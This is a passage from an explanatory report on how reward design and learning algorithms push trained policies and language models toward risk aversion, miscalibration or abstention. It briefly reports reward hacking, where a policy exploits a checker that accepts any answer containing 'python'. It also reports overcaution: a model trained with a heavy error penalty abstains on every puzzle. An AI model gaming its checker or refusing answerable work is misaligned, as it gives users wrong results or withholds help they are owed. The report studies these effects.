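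Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, prove that this can make a standard algorithm completely risk-averse. The algorithm, ε-greedy, keeps the average payoff of each option. In round t, it picks the option with the best average so far with probability 1 − ε_t, and otherwise explores by picking at random. The theorem has these conditions:

- The exploration rate ε_t shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite.
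- One option has a certain payoff, and no other option has a higher mean.
- Every other option's payoff has a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean. (The argument also works for a coin flip between equal gains and losses, like the altered product.)

Under these conditions, the probability that ε-greedy picks the certain option tends to 1. By Haupt and Narayanan's definition, a risk-neutral learner would eventually pick options with equal means equally often.

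The proof runs as follows.

1. Options with lower means drop out. Exploration never quite ends, so the learner's averages for them approach their true means, and it picks them less and less. It is then enough to compare the certain option with one risky option that has the same mean.
2. Subtract the certain payoff from everything, so that the certain option pays 0. Only one number now matters, the running total X of the risky option's payoffs. While X is above zero, the learner picks the risky option with probability 1 − ε_t/2. While X is below zero, it does so with probability ε_t/2.
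3. X is therefore a random walk that takes a step in almost every round while it is above zero and hardly moves while it is below. Over time it wanders far from zero, and the time since it last crossed zero grows without limit.
4. To be above zero after all that time, X must have stayed positive through nearly as many steps as there were rounds. A symmetric random walk stays positive for n steps with a probability of about 1/√(πn), which is 5.6% for 100 steps and 0.56% for 10,000. Below zero, X takes so few steps that it can easily stay there. The probability of finding X above zero therefore shrinks to nothing.

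Most of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations of ε-greedy use an exploration rate of 1/t. With two options, the policy then tries the one that has fallen behind about once, on average, between rounds 1,000 and 10,000.

The simulations suggest that the effect doesn't depend much on the exact conditions. The learner still mostly chose the certain option when the risky payoff had a skewed, exponential distribution. When every option with the highest mean payoff was risky, it chose the less risky ones more often, though not exclusively.

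Preferring one of two options with equal means doesn't reduce the expected reward. When one option is strictly better, ε-greedy eventually finds it, but this can take a long time. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, the risky option's reward is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.2, so it averages 0.1, while the certain option always gives 0. After 1,000 rounds, the learner still picked the certain option more than half the time.

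Unbiased estimates of each option's mean do not make the learner risk-neutral. When Haupt and Narayanan divided each payoff by the probability of the choice that produced it, which makes the estimates unbiased, the learner became risk-seeking in simulation. Dividing by the square root of that probability evened out the random walk's movements and achieved risk neutrality, but only with two options and plenty of exploration.

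The theorem doesn't cover policy-gradient learners, which store no averages and whose expected update stays unbiased throughout training. They have a milder form of the same weakness, because the expected update to an option's score is proportional to π(a), the probability of choosing it. An option that bad luck has made rare is therefore slow to recover. A reward model fitted to stored ratings seems closer to ε-greedy, because once the policy stops giving some kind of advice, the model's estimate for that advice stays roughly where the last few ratings left it.

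### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The proof that symmetric luck cancels also assumes that the update is proportional to the rating. GRPO's group normalization breaks this assumption because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's ratings, which itself depends on luck.

Bereket and Leskovec tested the consequences on forecasts of yes-or-no events, using the log score as the reward. They first simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable scores that picked a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category. With GRPO, the forecasts went to 1% for every category whose true probability was below one half and to 99% for every category above it. The calibration error, the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239. It fell to 0.002 when they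 left out the division by the standard deviation.

They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on outcomes from laboratory experiments to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. GRPO's calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, two other policy-gradient algorithms that don't divide, did about as well as GRPO without the division. All the methods were nearly the same in how often their forecasts fell on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

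Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of the group's answers say 70% while the other half say 90%. If the event occurs, the 90% forecast scores 0.25 higher than the 70% forecast. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores 1.10 lower. On average it scores 0.15 lower, so training without dividing by the group's standard deviation favours the 70% forecast. With the division, the two scores are always two standard deviations apart, whatever the original gap. The 90% forecast then scores 2 higher seven times out of ten and 2 lower three times out of ten, for an average lead of 0.8. Training now favours whichever forecast scores higher more often, however small the original margin, and for any event that is more likely than not, that is the one closer to 100%.

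Bereket and Leskovec's analysis shows that the distortion reinforces itself. The division does little harm when the policy's forecasts are spread evenly over all probabilities. As the forecasts gather above 50%, their scores differ more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. The division then shrinks the feedback that should discourage overconfidence, so the forecasts move further up and the imbalance grows.

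Every forecast in such a group faces the same outcome. When each of an advisor's runs has its own luck, as in the contract-bid example, the division instead works against rare large wins. Group normalization therefore does not always produce the same risk attitude, but in both cases it gives more weight to how often an answer wins and less to how much it wins.

### Coin flips in place of answers

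Levy tried to measure how much it hinders a language model to learn from outcomes instead of true probabilities. The model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and the training questions were grade-school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the regular version, the reward depended on the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one. In the randomized version, Levy treated each correct answer as a probability, so a problem whose answer is 40 got the label 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. A third version rewarded the model only for using the right format.

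Levy then checked how often the models gave the original correct answer. The share was about 0.75 after regular training and 0.675 after format-only training. After randomized training on 512 examples, it averaged about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.025 across runs with different coin flips. Levy concludes that the coin flips were usually harmful, not just uninformative.

That seems to contradict the base case. Under a squared-error reward, the true probability still earns the highest mean reward, so the flips should have slowed learning without misdirecting it. But 0.65 is only one standard deviation below the format-only result, and one of Levy's first two randomized runs ended near the regular result and the other near the format-only one. The training was also short for such a noisy signal. For a problem whose correct answer is 50, distinguishing an answer of 50 from one of 60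 at two standard errors would take 400 coin flips. Levy's model could pool what it learned across problems, but all its attempts at a given problem were scored against the same flip, so more attempts would not have averaged out the luck.

In a note dated October 25, 2026, Levy says the thesis's outcome-based results are weakened because the arithmetic experiment predates Bereket and Leskovec's finding and used GRPO with the division by the standard deviation left in. The distortion from this division could well matter here, since for a problem whose answer is 60, it would push the model towards 100, which counts as wrong. The experiment therefore can't separate the harm caused by luck from the harm added by the algorithm.

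Levy also trained models on real forecasting questions that had already resolved, letting them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noise in the outcomes. This is the opposite of the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found, so the division doesn't obviously explain it.

Replacing outcomes with estimates of the odds removes most of the luck from the reward. Levy did this with prices from 512 Polymarket questions, and the small Qwen model's average score against those prices improved from −1.66 to −0.42, better than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −0.62. Levy thinks learning from sampled outcomes is probably possible but orders of magnitude slower. Qwen3-4B's good calibration after training on single laboratory results supports the claim that it is possible. The shop owner has no market price for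 her new product, so her advisor would have to learn from sampled outcomes.

### Flipped rewards are a different kind of noise

Many more papers study noise in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a model's mathematical answers or runs its code and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers flip some of these rewards on purpose or study the mistakes real checkers make. Their conclusions range from "mostly harmless" to "destructive".

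Flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions did little harm in an experiment by Lv and colleagues, included in the survey of 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). A Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found greater harm. A model trained entirely on wrong answer keys scored 8–10% lower on mathematics than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for its format.

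These experiments involve different errors. The simplest case is a checker that makes random mistakes, accepting a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejecting a right one with probability ρ₁. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the mean observed reward is then

(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · (true reward) + ρ₀

The checker's errors don't average to zero for each answer. A right answer already has the maximum reward, so an error can only lower it, while an error can only raise a wrong answer's reward. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the mean rewards are 0.1 and 0.8. Right answers still have the higher mean, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Mean-zero luck leaves the mean gap between the shop owner's options at 1.

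Whether a smaller gap changes the final policy depends on the rest of the training setup. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse training without a KL penalty. They use J for the factor that shrinks the gap, 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. In their model, training with any positive J reaches the same final accuracy as training with clean rewards, only more slowly. At J = 0 the policy learns nothing, and at negative J wrong answers come to dominate. Their experiments on Python programming tasks show the same switch at J = 0.

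In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove that, with a KL penalty, flipped rewards lead to a strictly worse final policy, however long training lasts. Suppose the starting model gives a right and a wrong answer equal probability, and the penalty weight β is 0.5. With clean rewards, the closed-form policy for the KL-penalized objective picks the right answer with probability 0.88. If flips reduce the gap in expected reward between the two answers from 1 to 0.7, that probability drops to 0.80, because the penalty stays the same while the incentive to favor the right answer shrinks. Mean-zero luck would leave the probability at 0.88.

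Even random flips can do more damage than either theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points depending on the model and the task. Part of the loss may come from the training setup, since restoring a common limit on update size recovered about 6 points.

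A wrong answer key marks the same wrong answer as correct every time the question comes up, so repetition reinforces the error instead of averaging it out as it would random noise. Zhu and Kang took their wrong keys from the model's own mistakes, which the model reproduced easily, earning an average reward 149% higher than on clean data. They also found that at least 16% of the keys were right in a dataset that other researchers had treated as 100% wrong, which explains why some earlier work had looked so reassuring. Human errors did similar harm. Models trained on 600 database queries with their original labels, 62% of which needed correcting, were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected versions.

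The worst errors are those that a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. But an error tied to particular answers can also help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that scoring a common but mediocre answer too low can speed up learning, because it keeps the policy from getting stuck on that answer.

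One result still lacks an agreed explanation. Completely random rewards have the same mean for every answer, so the expected policy-gradient update is zero. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that training on random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Candidate explanations include the clipping of large updates, which makes them no longer proportional to the reward, and test questions that the model had already seen. (In Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiments, clipping caused no detectable bias.)

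Studies of random flips usually give every right answer the same chance of rejection. With outcome-conditioned ratings, the chance of an undeserved bad rating depends on how risky the advice is. The owners in the earlier example click thumbs-up after any profit. The risky option has the highest mean, so we count it as the right answer. It fails to get a thumbs-up half the time, so ρ₁ is 0.5. The safe option is then a wrong answer that always gets a thumbs-up, so ρ₀ is 1. For this pair, J is −0.5, and by Rad and colleagues' rule, training should move towards the wrong answer, as the mean-rating rule also predicts.

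## Why does harsher punishment of losses make the policy risk-averse?

Suppose the shop owner adds one rating point for every $1,000 the advice earns her and takes off λ points for every $1,000 it loses. Her reference point is breaking even, so her rating curve is

g(x) = x if x ≥ 0
g(x) = λx if x < 0

With λ = 2, the new product gets a rating of 10 when it sells and −8 when it doesn't. Its mean outcome is 3, and a certain profit of 3 would get a rating of 3. The product's two outcomes are equally far from that mean, but selling adds 7 points to the rating of 3 and not selling takes off 11. These differences no longer cancel, so the product's mean rating is only 1.

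### The charge for expected losses

To get the mean rating of any option, split its outcome into a gain and a loss. The gain is X when X is positive and zero otherwise. The loss is −X when X is negative and zero otherwise. The outcome is then the gain minus the loss, and the rating is the gain minus λ times the loss. Taking averages gives

E[X] = E[gain] − E[loss]
E[g(X)] = E[gain] − λ · E[loss]

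and subtracting the first line from the second leaves

E[g(X)] = E[X] − (λ − 1) · E[loss]

The mean rating is therefore the mean outcome minus a penalty of λ − 1 points per unit of expected loss. In *Analysis of Financial Decision Making with Loss Aversion*, Koekebakker and Zakamouline (2008) derive the same penalty for investors, with extra terms for curves that also bend above or below the reference point.

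The new product loses 4 half the time, so its expected loss is 2. The contract bid loses 2 nine times in ten, so its expected loss is 1.8.

| Option | Mean outcome | Expected loss | Mean rating, λ = 1.5 | λ = 1.85 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Long shot | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | −0.33 | −0.6 |

Training favours the risky option when λ is below 1.5 and the safe option when λ is above it. The client-rating experiment gave a ratio of 1.85, so a policy trained on equally asymmetric ratings would choose the safe option, giving up $1,000 per decision in exchange for certainty.

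A KL penalty makes the switch gradual. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy recommends each of the two leading options with probability 0.46 at λ = 1.5. At λ = 2, the probabilities are about 0.69 for the safe option, 0.26 for the risky one and 0.05 for the long shot. The mean outcome is then 2.21, which is worse than the 2.57 that straight ratings produce. It is still better than the untrained policy's 2.07, mainly because the asymmetric ratings also steer the policy away from the long shot.

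At λ = 2, the risky option's mean rating of 1 is above the untrained policy's average of 0.8, so training at first makes the policy recommend the risky option slightly more often. This soon reverses, because the average rating rises as the safe option becomes more common relative to the long shot. Someone who checked the advisor too early might conclude that the ratings had made it more willing to take risks.

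### When outcomes follow a bell curve

Most advice has more than two possible results. If the outcomes have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, we can write X = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. A loss occurs when Z is below −μ/σ. Averaging −(μ + σZ) over those cases gives

E[loss] = σ · φ(μ/σ) − μ · Φ(−μ/σ)

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability of a loss. The first term follows because the integral of zφ(z) from −∞ to any point c is −φ(c).

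At μ = 0, the second term disappears and φ(0) is about 0.4, so the penalty is about 0.4(λ − 1)σ. With λ = 2, a standard deviation of 5 lowers the expected rating by about 2 points. The expected loss shrinks quickly as the mean rises, to about 0.083σ when the mean is one standard deviation above zero and less than 0.01σ when it is two above. Advice that almost never loses money therefore gets an expected rating close to its mean outcome, unless λ is very large.

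Uncertainty also has little effect on the mean rating far below zero. An option that loses nearly every time has a mean rating close to λ times its mean outcome, which is the rating a certain loss equal to that mean would get. Uncertainty has the most effect when the outcomes fall on both sides of the reference point.

### Jensen's inequality

The owner's curve has a slope of λ below zero and 1 above it. If λ is greater than 1, the curve flattens as outcomes improve, which makes it concave. For every concave curve, Jensen's inequality holds:

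E[g(X)] ≤ g(E[X])

This is because the curve is concave, so there is a straight line that touches it at the mean outcome and is never below it. If the ratings were on this line, their average would be the line's height at the mean outcome, which is g(E[X]). The real ratings are on or below the line, so their average can't be higher than g(E[X]).

If the curve is convex, the line lies below it and the inequality reverses, so an uncertain option gets a bonus. The owner's curve would be convex if she were lenient about losses. With λ = 0.5, the new product's mean rating would be 4, although its mean outcome is 3.

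Jensen's inequality compares an uncertain option with a certain outcome of the same mean. It doesn't show that the safe option beats a risky one with a higher mean, because that depends on how much the ratings penalize risk.

A harsh rater can do harm even if better results always get better ratings. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies raters who are biased but still rank options correctly on average. This is a reasonable assumption in the paper's model, where each option has a fixed true reward. In one example, a rater turns a true reward r, between 0 and 1, into an average rating of r². Rewards of 0.5 and 0.45 get ratings of 0.25 and about 0.20, so they are ranked correctly. But suppose the 0.45 is the average of a coin flip between 0 and 0.9. If the rater sees the result and squares it, the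 coin flip's mean rating is about 0.41, which beats the certain 0.5's rating of 0.25. The shop owner's ratings favor the safe option instead. With λ = 2, she always rates a better outcome higher, yet her mean rating for the safe option is above her mean rating for the risky one.

### Small stakes show the difference between a kink and a bend

Not every concave curve has a kink. If g bends smoothly, we can approximate it near the mean outcome by

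g(X) ≈ g(μ) + g′(μ)(X − μ) + ½ g″(μ)(X − μ)²

The middle term averages zero, and the average of (X − μ)² is the variance, so

E[g(X)] ≈ g(μ) + ½ g″(μ)σ²

On a smooth concave curve, g″ is negative, and risk lowers the mean rating by half the size of g″ times σ². If the curve has a kink at the mean, the reduction grows with σ rather than σ². For example, a coin flip between a gain and a loss of 7 has a mean rating of −3.5 on both the kinked curve with λ = 2 and the smooth curve g(x) = x − x²/14. If the stakes shrink to 0.7, the mean rating is −0.35 on the kinked curve and −0.035 on the smooth one. At 0.07, the mean ratings are −0.035 and −0.00035.

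Economists call the kinked case first-order risk aversion and the smooth case second-order. Epstein and Zin (1990) use the distinction in *'First-order' risk aversion and the equity premium puzzle* to explain why investors might demand high returns on shares even though national consumption, the relevant risk in their model, varies little from year to year. Segal and Spivak (1996) prove in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability* that first-order risk aversion always comes from some kind of kink.

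A kink can make a person demand a much larger average gain than a smooth curve would. In Gabaix (2003), *14.13 Economics and Psychology (Lecture 5)*, a person faces a coin flip with a standard deviation of 50 cents. With a kink at λ = 2, the person will take the flip only if it earns at least about 17 cents on average. In general, it must earn (λ − 1)/(λ + 1) standard deviations. Somebody with $10,000 and a fairly typical smooth curve would take it for an average gain of 0.0025 cents. The same lecture shows that a smooth curve poorly describes people who are cautious about small bets. Under such a curve, anyone who turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth would also have to turn down a coin flip that might lose $1,000, no matter how large the prize.

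With a kink in the rating curve, shrinking a venture may not make it acceptable to the advisor. Suppose λ is 3 and the owner can also do nothing, which is rated 0. The new product's mean rating is then −1, so training favours doing nothing. If she orders a tenth as much stock, the mean rating is −0.1, and training still favours doing nothing. With a smooth curve, a small enough order would rate above doing nothing, because the product makes money on average and the penalty for risk shrinks faster than the profit.

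Koekebakker and Zakamouline find the same thing for investors. Their loss-averse investor buys a risky asset only if its expected gain over the safe return is more than λ times its expected shortfall. They suggest this might explain why about 48% of participants in one study of retirement accounts owned no shares. But Epstein and Zin acknowledge that transaction costs could explain why people diversify their portfolios too little, and such costs might also explain why people own no shares.

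A kinked curve also doesn't penalize spread in itself. Koekebakker and Zakamouline compare two lotteries with four equally likely results: A pays −10, −5, 5 or 10, and B pays −12, −3, 5 or 10. Both average zero and have an expected loss of 3.75, so the owner's curve gives them equal mean ratings, although B has the larger standard deviation (8.34 against 7.91). If the curve also flattens as losses grow, B gets the higher mean rating. The principals in König-Kersting and colleagues' bonus experiment seem to have had such a curve, since they paid about as much after losing 80 points as after losing 20. Training on their bonuses could make a policy avoid small losses without making it much more averse to severe losses than to moderate ones.

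### Constants, scales and reference points

An owner who adds 5 points to every rating doesn't change the learned policy. The extra 5 cancels in the average push, as a baseline does, and in the KL formula when the probabilities are rescaled. Ji and colleagues also treat a constant shift as trivial.

Multiplying every rating by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, but it has the same effect as dividing β by that number. If the owner with λ = 2 doubles all her ratings, the probability of the safe option at β = 1 rises from 0.69 to 0.88. The policy looks more cautious only because it has moved further from its starting point in the same direction. With straight ratings, doubling would move it further towards the risky option. A rater who takes off 1 point per unit of loss and adds only half a point per unit of gain has the same λ as one who takes off 2 and adds 1, so both make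 the policy equally risk-averse over outcomes.

In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels a scale factor common to all the ratings, as the formula in *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows. λ doesn't cancel, because it changes only some of the ratings. For example, in a group of three runs, two risky runs recommend the new product, which sells once and fails once, and a safe run recommends the standing order. Raising λ from 1 to 2 raises the safe run's score from −0.12 to +0.09 and lowers the combined score of the two risky runs from +0.12 to −0.09.

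The extra penalty for losses is λ − 1 times the expected shortfall below the reference point r. Changing r therefore changes the value of λ at which the safe option begins to score higher than the risky one.

| Reference point | The safe option wins when λ is above |
|---|---|
| −4 or lower | never |
| −2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.67 |
| 8 or higher | never |

If the reference point is −4 or lower, no outcome of the safe or risky option counts as a loss. The curve is then straight over all three options' outcomes, and training favours the highest mean. Something similar happens if the owner is very demanding and regards anything under 30 as a failure. A winning bid just reaches 30, and she penalises every other outcome at the same rate. Her harshness then scales all the penalties by the same factor, so training again favours the risky option.

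Caution is strongest when she judges advice against the standing order's profit of 2. The safe option then never falls short, while the risky one falls short by 6 half the time, so λ = 4/3 is enough to shift the preference to the safe option. This reference point is also quite plausible. Koekebakker and Zakamouline use the safe return as their investor's benchmark because people are likely to be disappointed when a risky asset earns less.

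Whether a policy learns to buy insurance can depend on what the rater regards as normal. According to *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021), a person with first-order risk aversion may buy full cover even when it costs more than the expected damage. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of needing a $500 repair, and a warranty costs $70. With λ = 2 and one point per dollar, an owner who counts any payment as a loss rates the warranty at −140 and going without it at −100 on average. Training then favours skipping the warranty, which is also cheaper on average. An owner who regards $70 as a normal running cost rates the warranty at 0 and going without it at −23 on average, so training favours buying it.

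Owners may also judge each piece of advice by what they expected from it. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from film ratings that links higher expectations after award nominations to later disappointment. In the extreme case, the reference point is each option's own mean, so a higher average profit no longer raises the rating. At λ = 2, the mean ratings are 0 for the safe option, −3.5 for the risky one and −2.88 for the long shot. Training would favour the advice with the least surprising outcomes, even if it earned almost nothing. If the advisor's own forecasts set the expectations, it could also get higher ratings by promising less. Real raters, unlike those in this extreme case, presumably care about the money as well, but the case suggests that asking people whether advice "met expectations" is a risky way to collect ratings.

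### Raters who disagree about what counts as a loss

Thousands of owners won't share one reference point. Suppose each has the same λ, and the training program averages their ratings. At any outcome x, owners whose reference point is above x have a curve with slope λ there, and the others have slope 1. The slope of the average curve is

1 + (λ − 1) · (share of owners with a reference point above x)

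If the reference points are spread out, this share falls gradually as x rises, so the average curve is smooth even though each individual curve has a kink.

For normally distributed outcomes and reference points, both with mean zero, the arithmetic is simple. Let τ be the standard deviation of the reference points. Compared with a certain outcome of zero, the charge for uncertainty is about

0.4(λ − 1) · ( √(σ² + τ²) − τ )

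With λ = 2 and τ = 3, the penalty for a small gamble with σ = 0.3 is about 0.006 points, compared with 0.12 if every owner's reference point were zero. For a large gamble with σ = 7, the penalty is 1.84 points, compared with 2.79. Disagreement among raters therefore removes most of the policy's caution about small gambles, but much less of its caution about large ones.

This smoothing could also mislead a developer who tries to measure λ from pooled ratings. Very small gains and losses would get nearly symmetric ratings, so the developer could estimate a λ of about 1 even though every rater has a λ of 2. The smoothing also works only when the policy can't tell the raters apart. If owners reveal their reference points in their requests, for instance by mentioning that they must cover this month's rent, a reward model could learn a separate kink for each kind of owner.

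### Unequal learning rates

A learner can become cautious even if its ratings are perfectly even. Some reinforcement learning programs keep a running estimate v of what an option is worth and move it towards each new result x. In 2002, Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed using different step sizes for good and bad surprises. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule as

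v ← v + α(1 − κ)(x − v) if x ≥ v
v ← v + α(1 + κ)(x − v) if x < v

where α is the basic learning rate and κ is between −1 and 1. With κ = 1/3, a bad surprise moves the estimate twice as far as an equally good one.

Bellini and colleagues prove where the estimate ends up when the results are independent draws from one bounded distribution and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. If q is the ratio of the two step sizes, v converges to the value at which

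E[amount by which X exceeds v] = q · E[amount by which X falls short of v]

Statisticians call this value an expectile. It also appears in the economist Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, in which people judge a gamble's results against the value they place on the gamble itself.

With q = 2 and ratings equal to outcomes, the estimates settle at 2 for the safe option, 0.67 for the risky one and −0.32 for the long shot. The safe option ranks highest, as it does with lopsided ratings at λ = 2. If the owner judges outcomes against the safe result, the thresholds for the risky option also match exactly. Its estimate reaches 2 at q = 4/3, and the owner becomes indifferent at λ = 4/3, because in both cases the gains above 2 must equal the weighted shortfalls below 2.

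Improving every outcome by the same amount can remove the risk aversion caused by the owner's ratings, but not the risk aversion caused by unequal learning rates. Suppose each of the shop's results is 6 higher. If the owner's reference point is still zero, nothing counts as a loss, and her mean ratings are 8, 9 and 7.2, so the risky option now rates highest. With unequal learning rates, each estimate also rises by 6, to 8, 6.67 and 5.68, so the safe option still has the highest estimate. This happens because each option's reference point is its own estimate, which rises with its results, so the risky option's worse results still fall below it. A developer could use this difference to test which mechanism is making a policy risk-averse.

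The contrast between kinks and bends also applies to learning rates. With normally distributed outcomes and q = 2, the two-rate rule settles at about μ − 0.28σ, so the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation. Delétang and colleagues replaced the sudden change in step size with a gradual one, controlled by a parameter b that is negative for a risk-averse learner. Their estimate settles at μ + (b/2)σ², so the penalty is proportional to the variance. This formula is exact only for normally distributed outcomes; with uniformly distributed outcomes, their estimates settled at different values but still rose with b.

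Psychologists use such rules as models of people. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applies a utility curve to each surprise, and the resulting model fitted people's choices significantly better than the ordinary model did. But choices don't always reveal whether people dislike losses or learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the two-rate rule for a task whose only outcomes are 0 and 1, and notes that a higher rate for bad surprises can be interpreted as greater sensitivity to losses. In such a task, the higher rate lowers the estimates, but the option that yields 1 more often still has the higher estimate. Distinguishing a dislike of losses from unequal learning rates requires outcomes of several sizes.

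The policy-gradient methods described earlier have no such asymmetry unless a developer adds one, for example by doubling every update whose rating falls below the baseline. That would put a kink at the policy's current average rating, which moves during training. The shop owner could then rate gains and losses symmetrically and still get an overcautious advisor.

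## What happens when language models are trained with a larger penalty for errors?

The most direct tests of the loss penalty use questions with known answers. The model may answer or say "I don't know", and a program gives it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. Abstaining is the safe option, and λ is again the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain.

Models trained with larger penalties mostly behave as the mean-rating rule predicts, making fewer errors and abstaining more often. But some models became far more cautious than their reward justified, and group normalization can remove almost all of λ's effect on training.

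### The answering threshold

If the model would answer a question correctly with probability q, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when

q > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 1/2 at λ = 1, 2/3 at λ = 2 and 10/11 (about 0.91) at λ = 10. If the model gets a certain kind of question right 80% of the time, answering earns an average of 0.6 points at λ = 1 and 0.4 at λ = 2, but loses 1.2 at λ = 10. The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

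A similar threshold applies to the shop owner's advisor. A venture that gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails rates above doing nothing when its chance of success is more than λL/(G + λL). For the new product, which gains 10 or loses 4, this threshold is 0.44 at λ = 2 and 0.8 at λ = 10.

The experiments therefore test whether a larger λ makes a language model give up gains to avoid losses. They provide little evidence about how raters behave, because a developer programs the penalty. They also involve little luck, since a wrong answer to a maths problem is wrong every time and the model can often avoid it by reasoning better, whereas reasoning doesn't change the odds that the new product sells. If an error really is λ times as bad as a correct answer is good, the resulting caution is what the developer wanted, but an owner who takes off two points per $1,000 lost may not intend to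 encourage caution.

### Reinforced Hesitation

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each value of λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their most controlled test used logic puzzles in which every character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven characters. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, with no KL penalty.

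At λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues report that for λ from 1 to 5, errors were below 2%, and the model abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. At λ = 10, errors fell below 1%. At λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

The exact error rates are less certain than the overall pattern. Elsewhere in the paper, the λ = 1 model solves 77.5% of the puzzles and abstains on 19.5%, which leaves 3% wrong. A caption in the appendix gives an error rate of 10–15% for λ of 10 or more, which is hard to reconcile with the main text.

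Around training step 80, the λ = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, that share had fallen to about 10%, while abstentions on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the model had kept its ability to solve puzzles and was learning when to use it.

The λ = 20 model never recovered, although a better policy was available. Abstaining on every puzzle earns 0, but the λ = 10 model earns 0.559 points per puzzle even with an error penalty of 20. The λ = 20 model was therefore more cautious than its reward justified.

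Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested each version on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

| λ | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
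| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

At first, a larger penalty removes many more errors than correct answers. Raising the error penalty λ from 0 to 1 reduces errors by 5.2 percentage points and correct answers by only 0.9 points. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduces errors by another 2.5 points but correct answers by 19 points. That is a loss of 7.6 correct answers for each error avoided, which is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good.

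The models also tended to abstain on problems where errors were too likely to justify answering. The λ = 1 model abstained at least half the time on 154 problems, and the λ = 0 model got only 33.6% of its attempts at these right, compared with 88.5% overall. At λ = 10, the corresponding set had 878 problems, and the λ = 0 model got 75.2% of its attempts right, well below the 91% needed to make answering worthwhile at that penalty.

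Qwen3-1.7B was right only half the time on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and caution made it give up many more answers there than on the puzzles. It answered 54% of the questions at λ = 1, 21% at λ = 2, 7% at λ = 5 and fewer than 1% at λ = 10. Abstaining almost entirely at λ = 10 is easier to defend here than on the puzzles, because none of the medical models got more than 87% of its answers right.

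### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A possible alternative to training is to state the penalty for errors in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They gave each model the scoring rule, with a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, and told it to maximize its expected score.

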